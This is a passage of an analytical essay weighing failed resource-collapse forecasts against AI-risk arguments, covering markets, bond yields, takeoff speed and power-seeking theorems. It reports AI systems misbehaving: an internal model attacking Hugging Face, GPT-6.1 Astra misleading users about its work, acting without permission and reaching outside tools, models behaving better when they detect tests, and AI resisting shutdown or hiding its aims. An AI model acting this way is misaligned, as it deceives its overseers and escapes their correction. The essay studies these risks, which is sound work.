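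Simon received a cheque for $576.07 because the real cost of the basket had fallen by almost 58%. According to HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight*, he had first proposed a stake of $10,000 but cut it to $1,000, which saved his opponents more than $5,000.

The bet became a standard story in economics textbooks, but its outcome depended heavily on the dates. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) reran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61 of the 99 bets, with an average gain of 12.8%. He would also have won about 60% of bets lasting 25 years. The decade he bet on was among the 15 worst for him.

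Those 99 periods are weaker evidence than they look, because they overlap. The bet for 1980 to 1990 shares nine of its ten years with the bet for 1981 to 1991. The periods cover only about ten separate decades. An earlier study that Kiel and colleagues cite found that Simon would have won five of those decades by large margins, and would also have won a single bet over the whole twentieth century. That study's data end before the 2000s, when soaring metal prices helped Ehrlich's side.

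Simon was lucky in his dates, but a decade of rising prices would not have refuted his theory, since rising prices start the correction. The wager tested whether users and producers would respond strongly enough within ten years to outweigh everything else that affects metal prices. Some of the fall in the 1980s came from substitution, as telephone companies replaced copper wire with glass fibre, and some had other causes, such as the 1985 collapse of the cartel that had held up the price of tin. In the decades that Ehrlich would have won, manufacturers paid more for metal, but industry did not collapse.

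Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, argues that neither Ehrlich nor Simon understood what he was betting on. Prices reflect how scarce one resource is compared with others, so they may give little warning if resources as a whole are running down. This is a reason not to treat Ehrlich's $576.07 payment to Simon as proof that the earth has plenty of everything. The objection does less to weaken the narrower claim that a shortage of one metal leads people to use less of it.

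### Where prices did not help

A pessimist won another bet that ended at about the same time. Donella Meadows, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, told the story in a newspaper column. The climate scientist James Hansen had bet a sceptic named Ellsaesser $100 on record warmth. Within six months, 1990 had set the record by all three measures. Ellsaesser paid, but he attributed the result to luck and did not change his mind.

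One hot year proves no more than one decade of low tin prices, but the two bets differ in whether the people causing the problem had to pay for it. A manufacturer has to pay for the tin it uses, so scarcity gives it a reason to use less. A power company that burned coal in 1990 paid nothing for the warming it caused. Most of the people who would suffer from that warming lived elsewhere or had not been born, and they had no way to charge the company for it.

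In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on a list of environmental trends, including global temperature, greenhouse gases and the ocean fish catch per person. Simon refused, as *Care to Wager Again?* recounts. He considered these trends too indirect and wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy. That was reasonable, since his theory was about welfare. But many items on the list had no market price, and his theory gave much less reason to expect those to improve.

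In waters open to everyone, the price of fish can make a shortage worse. A crew that leaves a cod in the sea is unlikely to benefit from its offspring, because another boat will probably catch it first. As cod becomes scarcer, its price rises, and so does the reward for catching the last ones. Canada closed its northern cod fishery in 1992, after the stock had almost disappeared, and some 30,000 people lost their work. They could all see that fish were getting scarcer, but none of them could gain by holding back alone.

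Governments have corrected some of these failures by making the harm expensive. A 1990 law required American power stations to hold a permit for every ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted, and let them sell the permits they did not need. Their emissions fell by more than half in twenty years. Unpriced harms can therefore be corrected, but whether they are depends on politics. Ehrlich's critics are right that markets dealt with the scarcity of tin, but they can't assume that markets will correct a harm nobody has to pay for.

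### What customers will punish

Many AI failures hurt the people who pay for the AI. A company that buys a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision) will soon notice if the agent breaks its website. The company can then switch to a competitor, which gives the developer a strong reason to fix the fault. For failures of this kind, all three conditions hold about as well as they do for copper.

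Developers already advertise their models' good behaviour. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it claimed that the model was better than its predecessors at staying within the limits of a task and less likely to mislead people about its own abilities, according to Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. OpenAI said this meant customers could hand over work with more confidence. These are a seller's claims, but a seller probably wouldn't make them if buyers didn't care. An assistant that ignores instructions is a worse product, so some research on controlling AI pays for itself.

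The sceptic's best economic argument is that developers have a commercial reason to fix bad behaviour early. People who worry about AI often pass over this too quickly. The behaviours they fear most, such as deceiving people and acting without permission, annoy users of something as ordinary as a spreadsheet assistant long before they become dangerous. If the mild and dangerous versions have the same cause, a developer who removes the first may also remove the second.

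The argument is weaker for systems that customers never use, because market discipline starts when a product goes on sale. Стандарт reports that an internal research model played the main part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had never meant to release that model, so no customer could have rejected it.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI did respond to the July incident. Miranda (2026), in *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*, reported on 19 August that the company had stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks. Miranda links the decision to risks OpenAI had found in the forthcoming Astra, and Стандарт to the July break-in. The pause covered reinforcement learning for models OpenAI intended to release. The company used the time to strengthen its security, isolation and monitoring, and said it was ready to slow down again if it could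 not guarantee enough control.

OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September, after the model failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), which relays the Wall Street Journal's report, says that the model wrote better than earlier ones and was better at completing long tasks alone, but more often misled users about what it had and had not done. It also sometimes began work without asking permission, and it tried to reach outside tools and services when that might have been unsafe. Saachi Jain, who heads OpenAI's safety systems, said that the model did not quite meet the company's standard.

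A sceptic can fairly count this as correction. OpenAI saw a problem, gave up a more capable product that it had planned to sell within weeks, and tightened its rules for engineers. No law forced it to. Anyone who predicted that AI companies would release whatever they built, regardless of test results, would have been wrong about this model.

However, the decision shows only that OpenAI will delay a product when safety and sales both favour delay. Customers would have run into every one of the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, and a model that lies about finished work is hard to sell. The August pause is better evidence for the sceptic, because it followed harm to another company. But the July break-in had also compromised parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the other company was a well-known firm that could identify the attack and complain about it.

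InfoCity reports that OpenAI plans to investigate the causes of the faults in the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, put the model's base through more reinforcement learning, and build further GPT-6 models from it. The company had separately paused training of its most advanced models. Two pauses within about two months could mean that the company was learning to act promptly, that its first repairs had not been enough, or both.

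### Harm to outsiders, and the reward for speed

The AI-risk claim is about a much larger harm, most of which would fall on people who neither build nor buy AI. Suppose a company worth $500 billion can earn $10 billion by releasing a system that has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, ten times the gain. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, so even if the courts work perfectly, its own expected loss is only $5 billion, and it still profits on average. Insurance or stricter regulation could narrow the gap, though no insurer could pay for the worst cases.

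*The Economics of p(doom)* also concludes that society spends far too little on making AI safe, even under its more conservative assumptions about how much people value very high consumption. This conclusion takes the possibility of a catastrophe as given, so it isn't evidence that one is likely.

The sceptic's case is stronger for extinction than for ordinary pollution, because an AI executive would die with everyone else, while a factory owner can live upwind of the smoke. This gives executives a strong private reason for caution, and it may be part of why so many people in the industry have asked for help in slowing down. But it only works on people who believe in the danger and expect caution to make a difference. An executive who thinks a rival will build the same system three months later may decide that stopping would lose her the company without saving her life. A cod crew has the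 same problem when it expects other boats to catch any fish it leaves.

Competition made the correction of scarcity so effective because the first company to find a cheaper substitute for copper could take customers from the others. With AI, a company that pauses for the sake of outsiders loses customers to its rivals. The contest is close enough for this to matter. Стандарт reports that GPT-6 Astra beat the latest models from Anthropic and Google on many tests, but not all.

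Correction also requires a signal that people can trust. The quality of copper ore is the same whether or not a chemist is testing it, but in September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that models sometimes recognise a test and behave better because of it. The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra did reveal bad behaviour, so they are still useful. But a developer that releases only the models that pass could still release one that misbehaves only when it detects no test. A more capable model would presumably be better at telling tests from real use.

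How well the lesson of scarcity applies therefore depends on the kind of harm:

| Kind of AI harm | Who notices it | Who bears the cost | Closest parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, broken code | The customer, usually soon | The customer, then the developer through lost sales | Scarcity of a metal |
| An agent exceeds its permissions on a customer's systems | The customer, if the agent's account of its work is accurate | The customer and the developer | Scarcity of a metal, with a less reliable signal |
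| An agent breaks into another company's systems | The victim, perhaps late | The victim, unless the law makes the developer pay | Pollution from a known source |
| Users commit fraud or spread false information | The people deceived, if they find out | The public | Unpriced pollution |
| People lose control of an advanced system | Possibly nobody until it has happened | Everyone | Unpriced pollution |

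Predicting that AI will stay too unreliable to be useful is roughly like predicting that industry would run out of tin, because customers are paying developers to make it more reliable. The AI-risk claim belongs in the bottom row, where the record of the metal markets gives little reason to expect a correction. The history of pollution gives some reason, since governments have often acted in the end, but they usually had visible damage to respond to and time to respond. Whether they would have that time with AI depends on how fast the danger arrives.

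### What interest rates can show

Investors might still provide a warning, even if customers can't. Anyone who expects AI to change the world within a few decades has reason to save and borrow differently now, and if enough people did so, government bond prices would move.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, work out which way it would move. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today. So do people who expect to be dead. In either case, borrowers have to offer more interest to attract savings. In the simplest version of their model, the real interest rate r, which is the rate after inflation, is:

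r = ρ + g/σ

g is the yearly growth in consumption, ρ combines people's ordinary impatience with the yearly chance of extinction, and σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. Growth of 1% a year then gives a real rate of 2%, close to what rich countries were used to. Growth of 30% a year, their threshold for transformative AI that works as intended, gives a real rate of 31%.

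They also checked the link between real interest rates and growth against data. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, high real rates had tended to come before faster growth. None of these countries had grown at anywhere near 30%, so the evidence supports the formula only for ordinary times.

In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues had pointed out that 30- to 50-year real rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly mistaken. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) took up the argument, noting that in May 2023 the American real rate was 1.2% for one year and 1.6% for thirty. It held that the one-year rate was completely inconsistent with human-level AI within twenty years. But a one-year rate depends on what people expect over the next year, so it doesn't rule out human-level AI within twenty.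 The thirty-year rate is the relevant one, and it was not especially low for its time. The annual averages in FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* were all below 1.6% from 2011 to 2017.

Rates have risen a great deal since then. *US-Anleihen* (2026) reports a thirty-year real rate of 3.19% and a ten-year real rate of 2.78% on 23 November 2026. Four days earlier, the US Treasury sold ten-year inflation-protected bonds at 2.903%, the highest rate at such an auction since July 2002. Low rates can therefore no longer support the argument, though 3% is still far below 31%.

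It would be just as hasty to attribute the rise to fears or hopes about AI. *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026), which reports the auction, gives more ordinary reasons. Prices had risen by 3.8% in the year to October, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its interest rate in December. As recently as March 2026, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was explaining why interest rates did not yet reflect Silicon Valley's hopes for growth.

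A further difficulty is that most people who worry about AI hold views that would barely move the rate, even if every investor shared them. The formula allows a rough calculation, if the risk is spread evenly over the period:

| Chance of extinction that all investors expect | Addition to the real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2100 | 0.14 percentage points |
| 10% within ten years | 1.1 points |
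| 50% within ten years | 6.9 points |
| 95% within ten years | 30 points |

A rate of 3% is good evidence that investors as a group don't expect near-certain doom within a decade. It can't show that they reject a 10% chance by 2100, because that chance would change the rate by only 0.14 points, too little to distinguish from the bond market's ordinary movements. The argument therefore counts against the most extreme and urgent forecasts but has almost no bearing on moderate ones.

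Uncertainty could hide an even larger effect. People who don't know whether AI will make them rich or poor may save more as a precaution, which pushes the rate down. Chow and colleagues include this in a fuller version of the formula, which subtracts half the variance of consumption growth when σ is 1. If growth typically strayed from its average by 20 percentage points a year, the rate would be 2 points lower, enough to cancel the effect of a 2% yearly chance of extinction.

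Whether AI raises or lowers interest rates also depends on who gains from it. In a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. This can happen if the gains go mainly to people who own shares, while the people whose savings set the price of safe bonds expect to be worse off. Maresca (2025) found strong upward pressure on rates in an earlier model, where households race to build up wealth before AI arrives. Because reasonable assumptions can produce either result, the level of interest rates is not much of a guide to what investors expect from AI.

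Chow and colleagues also concede that growth might not reduce saving if AI mainly brings new kinds of goods, because people may then want extra money in the future as much as they do now. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". This exception weakens only the argument about explosive growth, since expected extinction would still raise rates.

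Bond prices seem to react to news about AI, but in the opposite direction to the one the simple formula predicts. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied American bond yields around 30 major model releases by leading companies between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around 17 releases near which forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their predicted date for general AI earlier. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13.

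Under a simple model like the one above, the average release lowered investors' expectations of yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or limitless abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to nearly 3 points. It is hard to believe that investors initially put the yearly chance of such an outcome at 3% or more, then lowered their estimate each time AI improved. Andrews and Farboodi consider other explanations, including more saving by the wealthy owners of AI companies and greater confidence in the US government's finances, but say they can't distinguish between them with their data. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), however, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download.

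Investors also have little to gain from correcting the price. Someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone in 2035 could sell long-term bonds now and hope that other investors take fright before then. If they don't, she loses money for nine years and can't profit from being right, because everyone will be dead. If such fears did raise the real interest rate, data centres would become more expensive to build, but so would houses and hospitals. A high copper price rewards people for using less copper, but a high interest rate doesn't specifically reward developers for making AI safer.

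## How fast the danger arrives and how many chances there are to correct it

People who worry about AI often say that scarcity develops gradually and leaves time to correct mistakes, while the danger from AI would be sudden and irreversible. But Meadows and colleagues also warned that scarcity would bring sudden trouble and leave too little time to respond. A sceptic can fairly ask why the same warning deserves more belief when it is about AI.

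### The lily pond

Meadows and colleagues used a French children's riddle to illustrate how suddenly the danger can arrive. A water lily doubles in size every day, and if left alone it will cover the whole pond in 30 days and choke everything else in it. The owner decides to cut it back when it covers half the pond. That happens on day 29, which leaves one day to act. On day 25 the lily covers only about 3% of the pond, so the owner has no obvious reason to worry.

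If the owner could clear the pond in an hour, one day would be plenty. The danger comes from growth combined with delay, and Meadows and colleagues listed several kinds of delay. Some pollutants take 20 years to cause cancer, so factories can release them for that long before doctors see the effect. A population can keep growing for up to 70 years after fertility falls below two children per couple, because so many young people have yet to become parents. Political institutions add a further delay because they almost never change before the need is plain.

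Suppose use of a resource grows by 4% a year, and people take 20 years to notice a problem, agree on a remedy and carry it out. By then use has grown by a factor of 1.04^20, or about 2.2. If use started at the most the earth could sustain, it has now overshot that limit and is more than twice as high. With growth of 1% a year, the same delay would leave use only 22% above the limit. Meadows and colleagues compared the problem to driving blindfolded on a passenger's instructions, which is safe only at low speed.

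### Why scarcity gave people more chances

Overshoot did happen in some industries. Whalers depleted one species after another, using more powerful ships and equipment each time, and Meadows and colleagues wrote that this could end only in the extinction of both whales and whalers. Governments acted very late, but their response still did some good because enough whales were left to breed. The International Whaling Commission agreed in 1982 to halt commercial whaling, and humpback whales have since recovered in much of their range, though blue whales remain far below their old numbers.

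Food shortages were usually local and partial, and most of the world's food supply was never at risk at the same time. When the monsoon failed in India in 1965 and again in 1966, ships brought millions of tonnes of American wheat, and Indian farmers sowed again the next season, some with the new high-yielding seed. People died in such shortages, but the survivors knew what had gone wrong and could prepare for the next one.

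World3 could not represent people learning from a small famine in another region, because Meadows and colleagues modelled the world as a single unit with one population and one food supply. The first shortage the model could produce was global.

The sceptic is right that the two warnings rely on a similar mechanism. The pessimists of the 1970s argued that problems would grow faster than people could respond, but in the cases that have come up since, people have usually responded fast enough to prevent the worst. Anyone who makes the same argument about AI has to explain why small failures would not come first, or why people could not learn enough from them.

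### The first-attempt argument

Yudkowsky and Soares offer such an explanation in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Set out in steps, it is:

1. Developers can safely test their methods of control only on AI systems too weak to take over.
2. The same methods must then work on the first system, or group of systems, that is able to take over.
3. That system will be in a situation that no test reproduced, because it will have a real chance of success and be able to recognise it.
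4. If the methods fail at that point, nobody will be able to repair the mistake.
5. Engineers seldom get something they understand so poorly right at the first attempt.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concludes that the methods will probably fail. An online supplement to the book, reproduced in the comments on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the tests to making a co-worker the pretend dictator of a town to find out whether he would be a safe dictator of a country. If he behaves well while the neighbours can still throw him out, that is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

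*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) adds examples from spaceflight. In 1993 NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapour leaked through a valve during eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on the ground had not reproduced those conditions. Engineers could correct the Viking 1 lander's software by radio, but in November 1982 one of their corrections accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and they never regained contact.

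Neither spacecraft failed because events moved too fast for the engineers. The leak went on for months, and Viking had been working on Mars for six years. The claim that nobody could repair a failure likewise requires only that the failure be irreversible, however fast it happens. A takeover that took ten years would be as final as one that took a week if people could no longer reverse it by the end. The tests would also differ from the real situation at any speed, as long as AI eventually becomes able to take over.

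Speed matters most to the last step, the claim that the first attempt will probably fail. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within weeks or months, so the strongest system anyone has studied is much weaker than the first dangerous one. In a slow takeoff, which lasts years, developers can study many systems in between, and the last safe one may closely resemble the first dangerous one. Yudkowsky answers that even if progress is continuous, developers must still move from safe systems to dangerous ones. He is right, but that move is easier when the systems are more alike. His better point is that a small gain in ability could cause a large change in behaviour if a system had been behaving well only because it could not yet win against humans.

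A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked whether any extinction threat gives people more than one chance. If none does, calling AI a one-shot problem adds little. Another commenter replied that an asteroid could, because if astronomers see it early enough, people can send a second mission to deflect it after the first fails. Launching a superintelligence is different because the first attempt could itself prevent a second attempt.

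A third reader restated Yudkowsky's argument as a control theory problem, in which a system drifts off course faster than anyone can correct it. This version resembles what Meadows and colleagues said about overshoot. The main difference is that people can recover from most shortages.

### Learning from smaller failures

Lawfare's review of the book identifies three unsettled questions, including what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, expects researchers to learn a lot about controlling AI from experiments during that time. He has accused Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that developers must succeed on the first critical attempt with the claim that they can't learn anything from earlier failures. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he has always asked whether they will learn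 enough. If so, the two sides disagree about how well lessons from weaker AI systems carry over to stronger ones, which we can't learn from the story of the Mars Observer.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that people sometimes succeed the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. Two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew their lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the moon's surface and back. Carlsmith thinks the central worry about AI is that developers can't rehearse like this. They can give a system a fake opportunity to take over, but the test is of little use if the system recognises it as fake.

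An alignment researcher in the discussion of *A non-review* gave a stronger reply. The researcher argued that developers will give AI systems the work of an intern, then a manager, then perhaps a mayor, before trusting one to run a country. Each promotion will give the systems new chances to do harm. To surprise everyone at the end, they would have to hide their aims perfectly through every promotion while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher expects increasingly large failures, and thinks that if people do lose control, they will have missed many chances to prevent it.

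Events in 2026 fit this expectation so far. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and GPT-6.1 Astra misled its users in tests, long before any AI system could take over the world. This counts against the idea that the first serious misbehaviour would leave no chance for correction. Other participants objected that developers already see such failures and patch them one at a time without fixing the underlying cause. Someone who learns to hide mistakes after each reprimand can also seem to be improving. The researcher also conceded that if AI models were deeply built into the economy and all turned malicious at once, they could do unlimited damage, quite possibly including extinction.

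### How slow a slow takeoff would be

In 2018 Christiano proposed calling an AI takeoff slow, rather than fast, if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He expects a slow takeoff because an AI system slightly worse than a revolutionary one would still be very useful, so companies would build and sell it first.

The term "slow takeoff" is misleading, because doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year. When Meadows and colleagues wrote their book, world industrial output was growing by 7% a year, and they thought that was already too fast for institutions to handle. A slow takeoff would give people more warning than a fast one, but much less time than they had to respond to shortages of copper or grain.

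In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson objected to a different part of the fast-takeoff story, in which one project improves its own AI until it is more powerful than the rest of the world, and outsiders notice too late. Hanson argued that progress usually comes from many small improvements made in different places, which others soon copy or buy, and that a project that began to pull ahead would attract attention long before it overtook everyone.

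The AI industry has so far developed more as Hanson expected. Several companies have models of similar ability, and they publicise each advance. But competition between them doesn't make their systems safe. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument applies to a group of superintelligences as well as a single one, and if rival companies use similar methods of control, those methods could fail for all of them.

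### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who rejected numerical estimates of extinction risk, also think that people will have plenty of time to respond. In a 2025 essay they distinguish between inventing an AI method and getting it into general use, which requires companies to turn new abilities into products, reorganise their work around them and satisfy regulators. Electric motors took about four decades to transform manufacturing, because owners first had to redesign their factories. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on the essay, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. He recommends that governments use the time to make society more resilient and help useful AI spread.

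Most of the economy seems to be changing slowly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three.

Slow adoption by ordinary firms gives people time to deal with AI's effect on jobs. It gives much less protection against a dangerous system inside an AI company, because the system could do harm before any bank or hospital had bought it. AI companies also adopt their own tools quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI as saying that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months.

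In a follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their argument about jobs depends on the speed of adoption, while their argument about misuse depends on resilience. They want many separate defences across society, because keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands is a single barrier that could break. These defences would also help contain an escaped AI system, provided it could not get through them all.

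Their critics dispute the timing as well. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a response from the group behind *AI 2027*, denies that advanced AI would spread slowly or that AI progress has strict speed limits. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects instead that a change can arrive gradually and still be unlike anything earlier technologies brought. If so, people may be able to estimate how long they will have from the history of electricity, but learn little from it about what they will have to deal with.

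### Whether AI progress has begun to feed on itself

A fast takeoff would most likely happen because AI systems were doing the research that improves AI. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this feedback would have to be to keep progress accelerating without more researchers or more computing power. They call such an acceleration self-sustaining. It requires that:

a × b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage growth in the efficiency of AI algorithms for each 1% growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so a is about 1. b is the proportional rise in research effort when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. c is the number of points AI gains when its algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, and Cunningham and colleagues put it at 6.5. The feedback is therefore self-sustaining if b is more than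 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point has to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

To estimate how much engineers' productivity rises with each point of a model's score, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point, or 60% of what a self-sustaining acceleration would require. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4% per point.

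On this evidence, a fast takeoff had not begun by September 2026. But the 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the return on each point is rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have been worth 19%, above the threshold. Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. If each improvement in AI leads to another 60% as large, the total is two and a half times the original improvement.

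Several bottlenecks could keep the feedback weak. AI systems can suggest experiments faster than companies can get the computing power to run them. Some improvements are also limited in size, since a program that uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI is more likely to accelerate first in coding, mathematics and other work that is easy to check, and improve more slowly elsewhere. That would limit the economic effects, but it is less reassuring about safety, because success at hacking is also easy to check.

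Whether people can keep up depends on both how quickly AI improves and how quickly they respond. Several recent estimates put the doubling time of AI's time horizon at about four months. The table compares growth at that rate with the resource example.

| What grows | Rate | Delay before people respond | Size by then, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a resource | 4% a year | 20 years | 2.2 times |
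| Industrial output, at its 1960s rate | 7% a year | 20 years | 3.9 times |
| AI's time horizon | Doubles every four months | One month | 1.2 times |
| AI's time horizon | Doubles every four months | One year | 8 times |
| AI's time horizon | Doubles every four months | Two years | 64 times |

A time horizon 64 times as long does not mean 64 times the danger. Still, a company that stops training within a month of a warning faces less growth in that time than the resource forecasters feared, while a government that needs two years to pass a law faces far more. The sceptic's argument from past shortages is therefore stronger for problems that developers can see and fix themselves than for problems that need new laws.

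### Losing control slowly

Some AI-risk claims describe a gradual loss of control rather than a sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose influence over their future as AI steadily spreads, even without a sudden jump in its abilities or an openly hostile system. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. That need shrinks as AI takes over those roles. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less to fear from unhappy citizens, and a company that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that doesn't.

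*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one way this could end, in which AI displaces so many workers that people can no longer afford basic necessities. More generally, it defines gradual loss of control as a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. Like the spread of lilies across the pond, such a process could look harmless for a long time and then end abruptly.

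This claim is much closer to a resource-collapse forecast than the first-attempt argument is. People can check it as events unfold, for example by measuring the share of national income that goes to wages. Some countries would probably suffer first, which would give others a chance to learn. It also describes what will happen if present trends continue, as *The Limits to Growth* did. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose power. Resource forecasters made a similar mistake when they underestimated how much people would change their behaviour. Workers who lose their jobs to AI can vote to tax its owners, as long as elections still decide who governs.

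The record of metal prices is less relevant, because a company doesn't make money by keeping workers it no longer needs. Pollution is a better comparison, because in both cases someone has to organise the response. People could also lose their ability to respond. Meadows and colleagues warned that overshoot usually reduces the number of people the land can support, which makes the later decline worse. Similarly, if workers waited until AI could do nearly every job, a strike would no longer hurt anyone. Gradual disempowerment could therefore become irreversible too, though people would have many more chances to stop it first.

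How much the failed resource forecasts count against AI risk therefore depends on the specific AI-risk claim. They are most relevant to gradual disempowerment, where people would have time to notice the harm and respond. They are somewhat relevant to a takeover that follows years of visible failures, and have very little relevance to one in which the first serious failure leaves no chance to correct it. But being hard to compare with past forecasts doesn't make a claim more likely to be true. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining is better evidence against an imminent fast takeoff than Ehrlich's failed forecasts are.

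## Whether it matters that an AI system can act against attempts to stop it

An AI system pursuing a goal might interfere with people's attempts to correct it if the corrections would keep it from reaching that goal. A copper shortage can't resist attempts to relieve it, such as telephone companies' switch from copper wire to glass fibre. People who worry about AI often give this difference as the main reason the failed forecasts of scarcity don't apply.

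An AI system's ability to act against attempts to stop it matters if it removes the reason the resource-collapse forecasts failed. Ehrlich was wrong largely because farmers and plant breeders kept finding ways to grow more food, and most of their improvements lasted. If something had undone each improvement, he might have been right. The comparison therefore depends on whether advanced AI would work against its developers, and on how well people have done against opponents that adapt.

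### Why many goals lead to the same means

The classic argument that it would comes from Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*. Set out in steps, it is:

1. A goal-seeking AI system chooses whatever it expects to advance its goal.
2. It can't advance the goal if someone switches it off, and it won't if someone gives it a different goal.
3. Money, computing power and access to other systems help with almost any goal.
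4. So unless its designers prevent it, an advanced system will tend to avoid shutdown, protect its goal and acquire resources.

These steps don't require the system to fear death or enjoy power. A system built only to win at chess would have the same reasons. But Omohundro claimed only that these tendencies will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and ended by discussing how designers might build systems that turn out well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea into his instrumental convergence thesis. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* summarises the thesis as saying that a few intermediate goals are useful for almost all final goals, so all advanced AI systems will pursue them. Bostrom went on to argue that catastrophe is the default outcome of building superintelligence.

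The strength of these tendencies would depend on the goal and the system's situation. A system that only has to add up a column of figures has little reason to resist being switched off, because it can finish before anyone tries. A weak system that resists its developers will probably lose, so it does better by cooperating. The argument is most worrying for a system that has an ambitious, open-ended goal and a good chance of succeeding if it resists.

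### What the theorems prove

Alexander Turner (not the Turner who compared World3 with later data) and several colleagues expressed part of this argument mathematically. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021) defines the power of a situation as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals.

Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Its goal assigns each of the four outcomes a random value between 0 and 1. The best of n such values averages n/(n + 1), so the agent can expect 1/2 if it accepts shutdown and 3/4 if it stays on. Shutdown is the best outcome for only a quarter of these random goals, so staying on is the better choice for the other three quarters. With 99 other outcomes instead of three, staying on would be better for 99% of them.

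The theorems extend this reasoning to more complicated environments and don't require values to be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Shuffling which outcome has which value produces different versions of any goal. If staying on offers a copy of every option that shutdown offers, plus others, then staying on is better in at least as many of these versions as shutdown is. Some of the results also require the agent to care enough about the distant future.

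*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* also gives exceptions. In one example, one action leads to a situation with a power of 3/4 and another leads to one with 2/3, yet the second action is more often the best choice, because gaining power can be a detour from the agent's goal.

A greater difficulty is that the theorems describe agents that always choose perfectly and whose goals are picked roughly at random. Developers don't choose goals that way. If they train a system to value shutting down on request above every other outcome, the number of other outcomes doesn't matter. Turner himself has since objected to the use of the theorems as evidence about the systems that companies actually train. Someone who worries about AI can correctly reply that developers don't know which goals their training produces, but that doesn't make every goal equally likely.

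### Objections from philosophers

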